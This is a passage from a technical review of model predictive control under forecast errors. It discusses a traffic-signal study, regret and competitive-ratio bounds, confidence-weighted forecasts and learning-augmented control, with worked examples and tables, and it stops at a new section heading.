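Anand and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of fitting a model to the average next state does not in general make MPC optimal. Such a model can still be locally optimal in two classes of problems. The first is tracking problems with a quadratic cost, smooth dynamics and bounded randomness. The second is economic problems with smooth costs and dynamics in which the optimal policy keeps the system within a narrow region.

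The conditions concern only one-step predictions, so they do not apply directly to models that predict whole trajectories. Checking them also requires V*, and finding V* already solves most of the control problem. The conditions explain why a closer fit need not improve control but do not provide a practical way to find a better model.

### Better traffic forecasts without shorter queues

*When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control* (Long, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) compared forecast accuracy and control performance on the same data. The study simulated nine intersections in Xuancheng, China, with demand reconstructed from 29 days of traffic records. It used the first 22 days to develop the forecasts and controllers and the last seven to test them.

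The forecasts covered the next 15 minutes, one minute at a time. Their average error was 4.03% lower than that of historical averages for total arrivals on each entry road, and 3.92% lower for individual movements, such as going straight or turning. During busy periods, the error for movements was 8.2% lower.

The controller could change the signals every 30 seconds. It planned 60 seconds ahead in five-second steps, minimizing an objective that combined queue length with a penalty for roads more than 80% full. Long and colleagues ran it separately with no information about future arrivals, with the forecasts, and with exact future departures from the source data. They also tested fixed signal timings and MaxPressure, a rule that sets the signals according to how much longer the queues are before an intersection than after it.

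| Controller | Average queue, in vehicle-seconds | Share of road-time at least 80% full |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 1,069,814 | 13.63% |
| MaxPressure | 851,685 | 9.59% |
| Planning without future arrivals | 851,022 | 10.37% |
| Planning with forecasts | 902,821 | 10.33% |
| Planning with exact future departures | 879,866 | 9.97% |

Queues were 6.09% longer on average with the forecasts than when planning without future arrivals, and 3.39% longer with exact information. These averages are uncertain because there were only seven test days. The 95% intervals run from 12.94% longer to 1.15% shorter for the forecasts, and from 7.24% longer to 3.08% shorter for exact information. Queues were shorter on three days with the forecasts and on four with exact information. The study therefore found no reliable benefit, but it does not show that the forecasts did harm.

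Since exact information did not reduce queues either, better forecasts alone were unlikely to help this controller. Long and colleagues identify several possible reasons. Only two of the nine intersections offered a real choice between signal settings, so most of the improvement in forecasts could not change any action. The controller's internal model also treated competing movements differently from the simulator, and the "exact" information gave the times when vehicles set out rather than when they reached the network. Finally, exact information reduced the time that roads were nearly full by 3.78%, which suggests that the controller partly accepted longer queues in exchange for fewer blocked roads.

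Long and colleagues had already corrected two timing errors in an earlier version, which used each minute's complete traffic count before the minute was over and counted some arrivals twice. To check that the corrected controller could use future information, they built an artificial case in which a burst of traffic was about to reach one of two similar queues. Knowing about the burst reduced the predicted value of the objective the controller minimises by 61.5%. But this test used the controller's own model, so it shows only that the optimiser worked.

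The results come from one small network and a simplified simulation. The controller also kept each planned signal setting for the full 60 seconds. A controller that planned several changes in that time might use the same forecasts better.

### Whether a better model always helps

In *On the improvement of model-predictive controllers*, Féret, Gepperth and Lambeck (2023) argue the opposite, that a better prediction model always improves the controller as a whole. They base this on three well-known control problems, on which they compared MPC using a neural network model with MPC using the simulator itself as a perfect model. They explicitly leave out the effect of other components, such as the optimiser that selects the actions.

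That restriction explains much of the disagreement. A perfect model gives the best possible plan if the objective, the horizon and the optimiser are all sound. It also automatically meets the conditions of Anand and colleagues. In the traffic study, only the arrivals were exact. The rest of the model was approximate, and the controller was judged by a measure other than its cost function.

A controller can perform worse with a perfect model than with an inaccurate one if another part of the controller is deficient. In the earlier unstable system, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), MPC with the correct model, N = 2 and no terminal cost never shrinks the state. If the model uses a factor of 2.5 instead of 2, MPC applies u = −1.25x, which shrinks the state by a quarter at each step and gives a total cost of 5.857x². The model's error compensates for the short window, so correcting the model without lengthening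 the window would make the controller fail.

The comparison by Féret and colleagues also includes a perfect model at one extreme. The more accurate of two imperfect models can have the higher control cost, as happens with the inventory forecasts. With neural models, an optimiser may also select actions whose results the model predicts too favourably.

To avoid much of this uncertainty, Long and colleagues recommend testing the existing controller with exact information about the future before improving a forecast. If the controller performs no better, the model, the objective or the range of available actions needs attention first.

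## Regret bounds when the forecasts contain errors

A longer window leaves less of the future out of the plan, but it also brings in less reliable forecasts. In *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, Zhang, Li and Li (2021) bound the regret of MPC by two terms, one for each effect. Their system is linear, with known dynamics and quadratic costs that vary from step to step. The controller knows the costs within its window exactly, but its disturbance forecasts contain errors. Leaving out constants, the bound is

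c^(2k) × D + (the sum of ρ^j e² over all forecasts).

Here D is the sum of all squared disturbances plus the square of the initial state, e is the error of a forecast made j steps ahead, and c and ρ are below 1. As the look-ahead window k grows, the first term shrinks, but the second grows because each further forecast adds its own error, though with a smaller weight. A long window therefore works better when disturbances are large and forecasts are fairly good, and a short one when disturbances are mild and forecasts are poor.

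One can calculate the trade-off exactly in the running example. Suppose the disturbances are independent with variance 1, the forecast errors are independent too, and MPC treats its forecasts as exact. Each forecast then replaces the variance of the disturbance it predicts with the variance of the forecast error in the regret. The table uses error variances of 0.2 for the current disturbance, 0.8 for the next and 2 for the one after.

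| Look-ahead k | Regret per step from forecast errors | Regret per step from later disturbances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.171 | 1.171 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.171 | 0.371 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.025 | 0.342 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.004 | 0.363 |

The third forecast does more harm than good because its error varies more than the disturbance does. A controller that gave it less weight could still benefit from it.

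The general bound has the right form but exaggerates the influence of the distant future. For the running example, the formulas of Zhang and colleagues give 0.618 for both c and ρ. With these values, each further forecast shrinks the first term to 38% of its previous size, while the true figure is 15%. The weight of an error also falls more slowly in the bound than in the example, partly because the bound has to hold for errors that add up. If every forecast is one unit too high, each action is off by 1 and the regret is 2.618 per step. If the errors are independent with a variance of 1, the regret is only 1.171 per step.

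### Judging each action from the controller's own state

The proof starts from the exact formula used in earlier examples, in which each action error adds (R + B²P) times its square to the regret. The error is the difference between the controller's action and the best action from the controller's actual state, given the true future.

The earlier run that starts at x = 10 and has an unforecast disturbance of +5 shows why each action should be judged from the controller's own state. The controller applies −6.18 where −9.27 would be best, and reaches 8.82 instead of 5.73. Its next action, −5.45, is the best one from 8.82, while the full-information planner applies −3.54 from 5.73. The difference of 1.91 between these actions is not a second mistake, because the controller has to correct a larger state. If it copied the planner's actions from then on, its state would stay 3.09 above the planner's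 forever. The controller's only mistake is its first action, which is off by 3.09 and accounts for the whole regret of 25.

Zhang and colleagues split each difference into three parts:

- the disturbances beyond the window, which the plan leaves out;
- the errors in the forecasts inside the window;
- a slightly wrong feedback gain, because the controller doesn't know the costs beyond the window.

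To limit the third part, the controller uses a terminal cost based on the highest possible costs. The error in this terminal cost shrinks by a constant factor with each backward step of the Riccati recursion, so a longer window also brings the gain closer to the correct one.

### From sensitivity to regret in three steps

The exact formula holds only for quadratic costs and linear dynamics without limits. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with inequalities that also cover nonlinear dynamics, limits, and errors in the forecast costs and dynamics. Its analysis requires each plan to end at a target state that the controller chooses in advance.

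**Sensitivity.** The argument needs two bounds on how optimal plans respond to changes.

- An error of size δ in the data for j steps ahead changes the first action by at most [q₁(j)|x| + q₂(j)] δ.
- Moving the initial state by one unit moves the optimal state and action j steps later by at most q₃(j).

The functions q₁, q₂ and q₃ must shrink to zero and have finite sums. Exponential decay of sensitivity is enough, but slower decay such as 1/j² also works. The bounds only need to hold within some distance r of the optimal path.

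The term with |x| accounts for errors in the dynamics and costs, whose effect on the action grows with |x|. For example, a planner that assumes twice the true effect of each action applies −0.414 instead of −0.618 from x = 1, and −4.14 instead of −6.18 from x = 10. An error in a disturbance forecast changes the action by the same amount in every state.

The per-step error is the distance between the controller's first planned action and the first action of a clairvoyant planner that starts from the same state and has the true data for all future steps. The clairvoyant planner's best path passes through some state x* at the end of the controller's window, and the part of the path up to x* is the best plan for reaching x* with the true data. The controller solves the same problem with forecasts in place of the true data and its own target in place of x*. The first sensitivity bound therefore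 bounds the per-step error by a weighted sum of the forecast errors, plus a term of order q₁(k)|x| + q₂(k) for the wrong target.

**Regret.** A per-step error moves the next state away from where the clairvoyant planner would have gone. By the second sensitivity bound, the effect of this shift on later states fades. The distance between the controller's path and the optimal path is therefore a sum of old errors with shrinking weights, and its square, added up over the run, is at most a constant times the sum of the squared per-step errors. If the costs are smooth and convex, this gives

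regret = O(√(optimal cost × Σ) + Σ),

where Σ is the sum of the squared per-step errors.

The second and third steps depend on each other. The second guarantees a small error only while the state is near the optimal path, and the third keeps the state there only if all earlier errors were small. The argument therefore uses induction. Both paths start at the same state, so the first error is small, which keeps the next state close enough to the optimal path for the next error to be small, and so on. The forecasts must be accurate enough, and the window long enough, to keep the error at each time step below a fixed limit.

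In the running example, q₃(j) is 0.382^j for the states, and these weights add up to 1.618. If no action is off by more than 0.1, the state is never more than 0.162 from the optimal path, however long the run is. Without feedback, a hundred such errors could add up to a distance of 10.

### What an error costs, depending on how far ahead it lies

Let S_j be the sum of the squared errors of all forecasts made j steps ahead. With exponential decay of sensitivity at a rate λ, the bound becomes

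regret = O(√(T × E) + E), with E = S₀ + λS₁ + … + λ^(k−1) S_(k−1) + λ^(2k) T.

If the forecasts are exact, only the last term of E remains and the regret is O(λ^k T), the same as in the 2021 result for time-varying linear systems. If the average size of the forecast errors stays constant, each S_j grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. For regret per step to approach zero, the forecasts must improve during the run, for instance because the controller learns about the system, and k must grow at least as fast as log T.

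The next table gives the cost of a single one-unit forecast error in the running example, assuming the controller corrects the forecast at the next step.

| Steps ahead | Error in the action | Regret | Relative weight in the bound of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.146 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.382 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.00007 | 0.090 |

A forecast error one step ahead adds about 2,200 times as much regret as an equal error five steps ahead. The distant error adds so little only because there is time to correct it. If the forecast of the same disturbance stays wrong by one unit from five steps ahead until the disturbance arrives, the total regret is 1.17.

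*Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) concerns a controller that follows a target and learns to predict its movement. The paper's regret bound weights all squared prediction errors within a window equally, whereas some other bounds discount errors in more distant forecasts.

In the running example, the square root in the bound of Lin and colleagues overstates the effect of small errors. Halving all errors reduces the regret to a quarter in the exact formula, but reduces the bound only to about half when the errors are small. With limits, however, the loss can be proportional to the error. For example, if the cost is (x − 2)² and x may not exceed 1, the optimum is x = 1 at a cost of 1. Choosing x = 0.9 raises the cost by 0.21, whereas without the limit, the same error of 0.1 from the optimum would raise it by only 0.01.

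### Errors of any size, and errors that must be small

Lin and colleagues obtain this bound in three settings, with different requirements for the forecasts.

If only the disturbance forecasts are wrong and the system is linear without limits, the errors can be any size as long as the forecasts stay bounded. Each plan can end at zero. The window must be at least about 13 steps long for the running example, using the constants worked out by hand earlier. A wrong disturbance forecast shifts the action but leaves the feedback unchanged. If the forecast of the current disturbance is always 1,000 too high, each action is 618 too low and the state settles 1,000 below where it should be. The cost at each step is very large but doesn't keep growing.

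Errors in the dynamics can make the state grow without limit, so they must be small. Suppose each action in the running example has four times the effect the planner assumes. The feedback u = −0.618x then multiplies the state by −1.47 at every step, so a deviation of 10 becomes −14.7, then 21.7, then −31.9. The second setting, which has quadratic costs, therefore limits the discounted sum of the errors in each set of forecasts.

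The regret bound also requires every model the controller might plan with to be controllable by a fixed margin. If a forecast put the effect of an action at 0.01 when the true effect was 1, a one-step plan that had to end at zero would choose u = −100x, and the state would jump from x to −99x. The requirement can hold even when the dynamics are not fully known. Lin and colleagues show that it holds for a linearised pendulum on a cart of unknown mass and for a power grid with unknown inertia, if the unknown value lies in a known positive range.

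The third setting allows nonlinear dynamics and limits. The forecast errors must again be small, and the window long enough. The target at the end of each plan must also lie within the distance r of the optimal state at that time, which is generally unknown when the plan is made. The theorem bounds only the cost, and it assumes that each planning problem has a solution.

### How restrictive the target condition is

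Lin and colleagues say the target condition is generally difficult to satisfy. The difficulty depends mainly on the limits, as their two inventory examples show. In both, the stock x must stay between −1 and 1, and each action changes it directly.

In the first example, the stock can fall by at most 0.8 per step but can rise by any amount within the permitted range. Three consecutive falls of 0.8 would exceed that range, so the limit cannot bind at three steps in a row. The sensitivity bounds therefore hold for every permitted initial state and target, provided the plan has at least three steps. Every permitted state is near enough to serve as the target.

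In the second example the stock can also rise by at most 0.8 per step. Alternating between 0.8 and −0.8 would minimize the cost but would take steps of 1.6, so the best plan alternates between 0.4 and −0.4, with every action after the first at its limit. In a plan with an even number of steps k that starts at zero and must end at −0.4, raising the end state by up to 0.4/(k − 1) raises the first action and every state after the start by the same amount. The influence of the target does not fade over this range, so no fixed λ works and the theorem gives no guarantee.

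Lin and colleagues mention that the controller can find suitable targets when all disturbances are small. It can solve the whole problem once with the disturbances set to zero and use the states of that solution as its targets. Their formula allows disturbances of up to (1 − λ)r/H, where H and λ are the constants in the sensitivity bound. For the running example, the general formulas for these constants give λ = 0.99 and H = 3.2, so no disturbance may exceed 0.3% of r. This limit is much stricter than necessary, because the disturbances never move the example's optimal path by more than 0.894 times the largest of them. Even disturbances slightly larger than r would be acceptable.

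Results that build on the theorem also hold only near the optimal path. *Sub-linear Regret in Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2023) uses the same sensitivity bound for a controller that learns its model, and the bound applies only while the state stays within a fixed distance of that path.

### Carrying out several steps of a faulty plan

All these bounds assume that the controller replans at every step. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument of Lin and colleagues to controllers that carry out m steps of each plan before replanning. Forecast errors then build up for m steps, and the dynamics may amplify them before the controller reacts. The bound multiplies the total forecast error by m and by the square of the largest amplification possible over m steps. This amplification can grow exponentially with m.

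In the earlier unstable system, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), an uncorrected error of 0.1 grows to 3.2 in five steps, and its square grows about a thousandfold. Cheng and colleagues also analyse a controller that replans only when the state differs from the plan by more than a fixed tolerance. One additional term in its regret bound is proportional to T times the square of the tolerance. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tolerance should be smaller wherever the system is sensitive or the forecasts have been poor.

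### An empirical test

Nguyen (2025), in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control*, tested the theory of Lin and colleagues on a simulated linear system with two states and two actions. The task was to make the state follow a point moving around a circle while the dynamics and costs changed over time. Nguyen added uniform random errors to the forecasts and varied their maximum size (the noise strength) from 0 to 1. One set of tests had errors only in the disturbance forecasts, and another had errors in all the forecast data, including the dynamics and costs. The main comparisons used horizons from 10 to 100 in runs of 100 steps, with five random seeds.

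The per-step error largely matched the theory. It fell exponentially as the horizon grew when the forecasts were exact. When only the disturbance forecasts contained errors, at noise strengths up to 0.5, the per-step error fell at first and then levelled off at a floor.

Nguyen also trained a small neural network to predict the problem data, using time as the input. More training made its forecasts more accurate, so the resulting regret shows the trade-off between forecast error and horizon.

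| Training steps | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Horizon 30 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 727 | 3,073 | 29,240 | 10 million | 260 billion |
| 100 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 33.8 | 34.7 | 34.6 |
| 1,000 | 40.9 | 3.06 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| 50,000 | 35.9 | 2.19 | 0.32 | 0.077 | 0.075 |

With good forecasts, a longer horizon reduces regret until only the effect of the remaining errors is left. With mediocre forecasts, the shortest horizon is best. With very bad forecasts, a longer horizon makes an already very poor controller far worse.

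Other results fit the theory less well. When the window was 10% of the run, regret peaked for runs of between 60 and 120 steps, even though only the disturbance forecasts were wrong. Nguyen suspects the cause is the terminal cost, which pulls the end of each plan towards the next target position regardless of where the target goes afterwards. At a noise strength of 1 in the disturbance forecasts, the best horizon was 20, and regret fluctuated and rose as the horizon increased from 30 to 100. An intermediate optimum agrees with the theory, but errors so far ahead should hardly matter if their influence fades exponentially. The standard deviation across the five runs ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 at this noise level, so the differences between long horizons may be partly chance.

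When all the data contained errors, the controller became unstable at a noise strength of about 0.2, and a longer horizon did not help. Nguyen attributes this to errors that made the assumed price of some actions nearly zero, but the true prices are at least 1, so errors of 0.2 cannot do this. A more likely cause is the second action, whose true effect on the state falls to about 0.1 during the run. An error of 0.2 can cancel or reverse that effect in the forecast. The theorem explicitly excludes models in which control is lost, so on this reading the instability confirms that this condition is needed.

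Nguyen's conclusions about growth rates go further than the evidence. Nguyen hypothesizes that regret grows more slowly than T for any disturbance forecast error, if the horizon is long enough. The theorem does not guarantee this for errors of constant size, and in the running example such errors make regret exactly proportional to T. The growth tests covered runs of only 20 to 200 steps, and their windows grew in proportion to the run, although the theory requires them to grow only as log T. Nguyen's solver could not handle nonlinear systems, so the target condition remains untested.

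Forecast errors can also cause only a small part of the total loss. In *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026), a learned controller charges and discharges a battery using forecasts of solar power and demand. Raising the forecast noise from 0 to 30% increased the regret per step by only 3.75%. The paper attributes this small increase to replanning from the battery's true charge, which partly absorbs errors that average to zero. Most of the regret came from imperfect training of the controller. The paper measures regret against another MPC controller, so its regret figures exclude any loss that the two controllers share.

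### How far the actions themselves are from the optimum

Regret measures cost. *On the accuracy of the model predictive control method*, by Angelov, Domínguez Corella and Veliov, instead studies how close the actions are to the optimal ones, for continuous-time systems with a fixed end time. Each plan runs to that end time, so there is no loss from a short window. The remaining errors come from measuring the state, forecasting the parameters and solving each planning problem approximately.

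Let ε be the average size of these errors over all planning steps. Angelov and colleagues bound the total difference between the controller's actions and states and the optimal ones over the whole run. The bound is proportional to ε in coercive problems, where the objective rises at least with the square of any departure from the optimal actions. In problems where the optimal action jumps between its limits, the bound is the sum of a term proportional to √ε and a term proportional to the time between plans. An occasional larger error therefore matters little if the average stays low, though the result requires every error to be below a fixed limit.

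A small example proves that the square root is unavoidable. The state has two parts, which start at zero and follow

x₁′ = p x₂ and x₂′ = u, with u between −1 and 1.

The prime means the rate of change. The aim is to minimise x₁ − x₂ at time 1, and the true p is 1. Increasing x₂ lowers the objective directly but also raises x₁ for the rest of the run. At time 0 the two effects cancel, and afterwards the direct effect is larger, so the best action is u = 1 throughout.

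The controller now replans every h units of time. Its first forecast is p = 1 + 2h, and all later forecasts are exact. This small error makes the controller apply −1 instead of 1 until it replans. With h = 0.01, the average forecast error is 0.0002, while the total error in the action is 0.02, a hundred times as large. But the objective rises by only h² = 0.0001. The controller applies the wrong action when the choice hardly affects the objective, so a large error in the actions need not cause a large regret.

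Angelov and colleagues also simulated the stabilisation of a spinning spacecraft whose fuel use is proportional to thrust. The controller's measurements contained errors, and it had no information about the random disturbing torque. As the number of planning steps rose from 160 to 960, the objective fell from 1.32 to 0.62. The controller's thrust differed from the optimal thrust mainly for short periods around the times when the optimal thrust switches. The ratio of the total difference to the square root of the average error, which includes the time between plans, fell from 0.60 to about 0.13 and stayed near that level for the three largest numbers of steps. This agrees with the bound, but the range of step sizes is too narrow to establish the square-root rate for the spacecraft.

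## How far to rely on a doubtful forecast

A controller with doubtful forecasts can ignore those that reach too far ahead or give them less weight. The two-part regret bound shows that a longer horizon can worsen performance, but Nguyen does not determine which horizon is best for a given level of forecast error. For systems with one state variable, a simple rule gives the horizon with the best worst-case guarantee.

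### How many forecasts to use

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information*, let an opponent choose both the disturbances and the forecast errors in a linear-quadratic problem. They measure each error relative to the disturbance itself. Forecasts made j steps ahead have a relative error of at most ε_j if, every time,

|actual disturbance − forecast| ≤ ε_j × |actual disturbance|.

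With ε_j = 0.2, the forecast of a disturbance of 5 must lie between 4 and 6, and the forecast of a disturbance of 0 must be exactly 0. Few real forecasts are that accurate in calm periods, but a competitive ratio requires a condition like this because the optimum may be zero.

MPC treats its k forecasts as exact and uses P as its terminal cost. With one state, and F standing for the size of the closed-loop factor, its competitive ratio is at most

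1 + a [(1 + F)(ε₀ + ε₁F + … + ε_(k−1)F^(k−1)) + F^k]².

The sum covers the errors inside the window, and F^k covers everything beyond it. In the running example, the constant a is 2.618, so k = 0 gives 3.618, the value for ordinary feedback.

Adding one more forecast replaces F^k in the bracket with (1 + F)ε_k F^k + F^(k+1). Dividing by F^k shows that the bracket shrinks if (1 + F)ε_k + F is less than 1, or

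ε_k < (1 − F)/(1 + F).

If errors grow with distance, the controller should ignore the first forecast that fails this test and all later ones. In the running example, the threshold is 0.618/1.382 = 0.447, so with errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the controller should use the first four forecasts.

| Forecasts used | Relative error of the last one | Bound on the competitive ratio | Average-cost ratio with random errors |
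|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 3.618 | 3.618 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.708 | 1.404 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.398 | 1.091 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.339 | 1.048 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.332 | 1.0420 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.335 | 1.0412 |

The rule minimises an upper bound on the cost rather than the cost itself. In the last column, each disturbance is randomly +1 or −1, and each forecast is off by the stated amount in a random direction. The fifth forecast still helps slightly in this case. With independent errors like these, a forecast used at full weight helps whenever its relative error is below 1.

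The threshold is so much stricter because disturbances can alternate. When they switch between +1 and −1, the later ones largely cancel in the full-information formula, so ignoring them does little harm. But an opponent can make all the forecast errors push the action in the same direction. In the running example, this combination reaches the bound exactly. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the bound is tight for general systems when forecasts contain errors.

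The rule is strictest for systems that correct deviations slowly. With R = 100, F is 0.905 and the threshold falls to 0.05, even though the controller needs 24 exact forecasts to come within 1% of the full-information cost.

Yu and colleagues also simulated a point following a heart-shaped path for 200 steps. The forecast of the disturbance j steps ahead had a relative error of up to j²/5, so the forecast for the current step was exact, the next could be off by 20%, the one after by 80% and the fourth by 180%. When all the forecasts were exact, the cost fell as the controller used more of them, but with these errors a controller that used only a few could do better than one that used more.

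Forecast errors matter more if measurements arrive late. A controller that receives the state d steps late must use its first d forecasts to estimate the current state, and errors in those forecasts pass through the uncontrolled dynamics into the estimate. In the unstable system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), an error about the disturbance three steps ago affects the estimate eight times as much as an equal error about the current one.

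### One confidence for all forecasts

Ignoring a forecast gives it a weight of 0, and treating it as exact gives it a weight of 1. A weight in between is often better than either. In the earlier example, the disturbances have variance 1 and the errors of the first three forecasts have variances of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.

| Use of the forecasts | Regret per step |
|---|---|
| All three at full weight | 0.363 |
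| The first two at full weight | 0.342 |
| All three at a common weight of 0.76 | 0.278 |
| Separate weights of 0.83, 0.56 and 0.33 | 0.249 |

Even the last row falls short of what Lin and colleagues call prediction power, because a controller could also combine old and new forecasts of the same disturbance.

Choosing these weights requires knowing how reliable the forecasts are. Without that knowledge, one can ask for two guarantees, consistency and robustness. Consistency is the competitive ratio when the forecasts are accurate, and robustness is a bound on the ratio when they are wrong. MPC with forecasts of the whole future has a consistency of 1, the best possible, but it has no robustness, because a large enough forecast error can raise its cost to any multiple of the optimum. Ordinary feedback ignores the forecasts, so its ratio in the running example is 3.618 whether they are right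 or wrong.

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* proposes a controller between the two. It multiplies every forecast by the same confidence λ, between 0 and 1:

u(t) = −Kx(t) − λG[ŵ(t) + Fŵ(t+1) + F²ŵ(t+2) + …].

The error in each action is then (1 − λ) times the error that ordinary feedback would make from the same state, plus λ times the error of a controller with full trust. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so with one state

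competitive ratio ≤ 1 + 2[(1 − λ)² a + λ² E/OPT],

where E is the regret of MPC with full trust in the same forecasts. The paper's bound for several states has the same form with other constants. If the errors are independent of the disturbances, the average regret is simply (1 − λ)² times that of ordinary feedback plus λ² times that of full trust. The next table gives this average per step for the running example, with forecasts of the whole future.

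| Confidence λ | Exact forecasts | Error variance 1 | Error variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.171 | 10.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.960 | 8.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.585 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1.171 | 1.171 | 1.171 |

A fixed positive λ reduces the harm from bad forecasts but does not cap it, because E can be arbitrarily large. One remedy in the paper is to follow the forecasts fully until their accumulated error passes a threshold, then use ordinary feedback for the rest of the run. However, a single period of bad forecasts can then stop the controller from using good ones later.

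The other remedy is to tune λ during the run. At each step, the controller chooses the λ that would have worked best so far, a method called follow-the-leader. With one state this is a regression through the origin:

λ = (sum of a × â) / (sum of â²),

where a is the weighted sum of the actual disturbances from some past step up to now, â is the same sum of their forecasts, and the totals run over all past steps. If the forecasts have always been twice too large, λ is 0.5. It also approaches 0.5 if the forecasts contain independent errors with the same variance as the disturbances.

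The bound for this self-tuning controller levels off as forecast errors grow, so it provides robustness to bad forecasts. But it also includes a term for how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time, and it assumes that all the forecasts are available at the start. *Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions* presents a controller that also learns online how much to trust the forecasts, for disturbances that arise from several hidden components.

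Like a wrong disturbance forecast, a badly chosen λ can worsen performance but cannot destabilise an unconstrained linear system. Averaging the actions of two controllers is riskier. Suppose one controller moves a two-part state from (x₁, x₂) to (4x₂, 0) and another moves it to (0, 4x₁). Either controller alone brings any state to zero in two steps. If their actions enter the dynamics linearly, the average action moves the state to (2x₂, 2x₁), doubling its size at every step.

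### Learning-Augmented Control

Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, extends the idea to nonlinear systems with limits and to forecasts that cover only the next k steps. The controller solves an ordinary MPC problem with a blend,

λ × forecast + (1 − λ) × nominal value,

in which the nominal value is a cautious default, such as a disturbance of zero. It adjusts λ as follows.

1. Wait until the true values for the whole window of a forecast made k steps ago are available.
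2. Calculate how far the blend was from those values, with less weight on the more distant steps, and square the result.
3. Find the slope of this squared error with respect to λ. Move λ a small distance in the direction that lowers the error, and keep it between 0 and 1.
4. Plan the next action with the new λ.

For a window of one step and a nominal value of zero, the squared error is (w − λŵ)². The update adds 2βŵ(w − λŵ) to λ, where β sets the step size. With β = 0.05 and λ = 1, if the forecast is +2 and the disturbance turns out to be −1, λ falls to 0.4. If the next forecast is also +2 and is correct, λ rises to 0.64. For longer windows, each new λ starts from the one used k steps earlier, so the updates form k separate, interleaved sequences of λ.

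The guarantee is a competitive ratio of at most 1 + 2√ζ + ζ, where ζ is a constant times the sum of three losses, divided by the optimal cost:

- the loss from the short window, which fades as k grows;
- the loss from forecast errors, E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the weighted squared errors of the forecasts and of the nominal values;
- the loss from learning λ, which grows like √(Tk).

The second loss is zero if the forecasts are exact and never exceeds E₂, however bad they are. If the optimal cost grows in proportion to T and k grows like log T, the ratio approaches 1 with exact forecasts and stays bounded otherwise. The formula can understate this loss. If the forecast and the nominal value are both one unit too high, so is every blend of them, and the squared error is 1, but the formula gives ½. Doubling this term would correct the bound without changing the conclusion.

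The conditions are more restrictive. An action that respects the limits for one possible value of the unknown quantities must respect them for all. A warehouse with a hard limit on its stock does not meet this condition, because an order that exactly fills the warehouse at one level of demand will overfill it if demand is lower.

For linear-quadratic problems, Li obtains a bound without the variation term that appears in the self-tuning controller's bound. Li also states that no policy can do better by more than a constant factor, but the proof starts from the cost of a controller with one fixed λ. It does not cover a policy that learns, for example, that every forecast is 3 too high and subtracts 3.

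### Tests under attack

Li compared the method with plain MPC, ordinary feedback and the self-tuning controller on a simulated robot that followed a curved path for 200 steps. All forecasts covered five steps. In the first test, Li gradually raised the forecast errors from 0 to 5, with five runs at each level. Plain MPC did well with small errors but got worse quickly as they grew. Both adaptive controllers performed much like plain MPC when errors were small and much like ordinary feedback when they were large.

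In the second test, the forecasts were perfect except in the middle third of the run, when large errors corrupted two out of every five. The cost of plain MPC became extremely high. Learning-Augmented Control soon reduced λ to nearly zero, kept its cost close to that of ordinary feedback while the errors lasted, and had the lowest cost over the whole run.

The timing of the attack suited the method because the errors recurred every five steps and each λ starts from the one used five steps earlier. Each of the five sequences of λ values therefore always coincided with the same phase of the attack. Irregular errors would be a harder test. The method also offers no protection at the start of an attack, because it must wait for a complete window before reacting.

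A third test used a nonlinear robot arm and the same kind of attack. Learning-Augmented Control had smaller jumps in cost than its competitors, and its confidence was steadier than that of the self-tuning controller, which had to use a linear approximation. This test does not meet the theorem's condition on limits, because the arm's position had to stay within 0.2 of zero while a disturbance acted on it directly. The method assumes that the controller eventually observes the true values without error, and Li leaves noisy or partial observations to future work.

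### Gradient updates with fresher forecasts

*Leveraging Predictions in Smoothed Online Convex Optimization via Gradient-based Algorithms* (Li and Li, 2020) reduces the influence of distant forecasts without an explicit confidence level. As with the power stations discussed earlier, the operating cost changes over time and changing the decision incurs a penalty. The paper's method, Receding Horizon Inexact Gradient (RHIG), adapts the earlier gradient method to forecasts that contain errors.

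RHIG uses the latest forecast for each gradient update of a planned decision. The first update relies on a forecast made W steps ahead, and the last on one made a single step ahead. Later updates therefore shrink the errors that earlier ones introduced. Leaving out constants, the regret is at most

ρ^W × (regret of the initial guesses) + the sum over j of ρ^(j−1) × (total squared error of the forecasts made j steps ahead),

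with ρ below 1. As with MPC, the best window balances the two terms. If the costs change enough relative to all the errors, the bound is smallest with an unlimited W.

Li and Li prove that every algorithm must incur a loss of the second kind in some problems, though with a smaller factor than ρ. For the running plant with a moving target, ρ is 0.95 and the factor in the lower bound is 0.146. The guarantee thus allows distant errors to matter far more than the lower bound requires.

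In simulations of a quadrotor following a target up and down, RHIG performed about as well as Averaging Fixed Horizon Control and Committed Horizon Control when forecast errors were small, and much better when they were large. Li and Li suggest that the other two methods do worse because they average plans based on old and new forecasts. In another simulation, the target's movement changed suddenly after 5.6 seconds, which the forecasts had not predicted. RHIG tracked the target better with a forecast window of W = 10 than with W = 1 before the change. It tracked worse with the longer window just after the change, but soon recovered.

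### The price of caution when the forecasts are good

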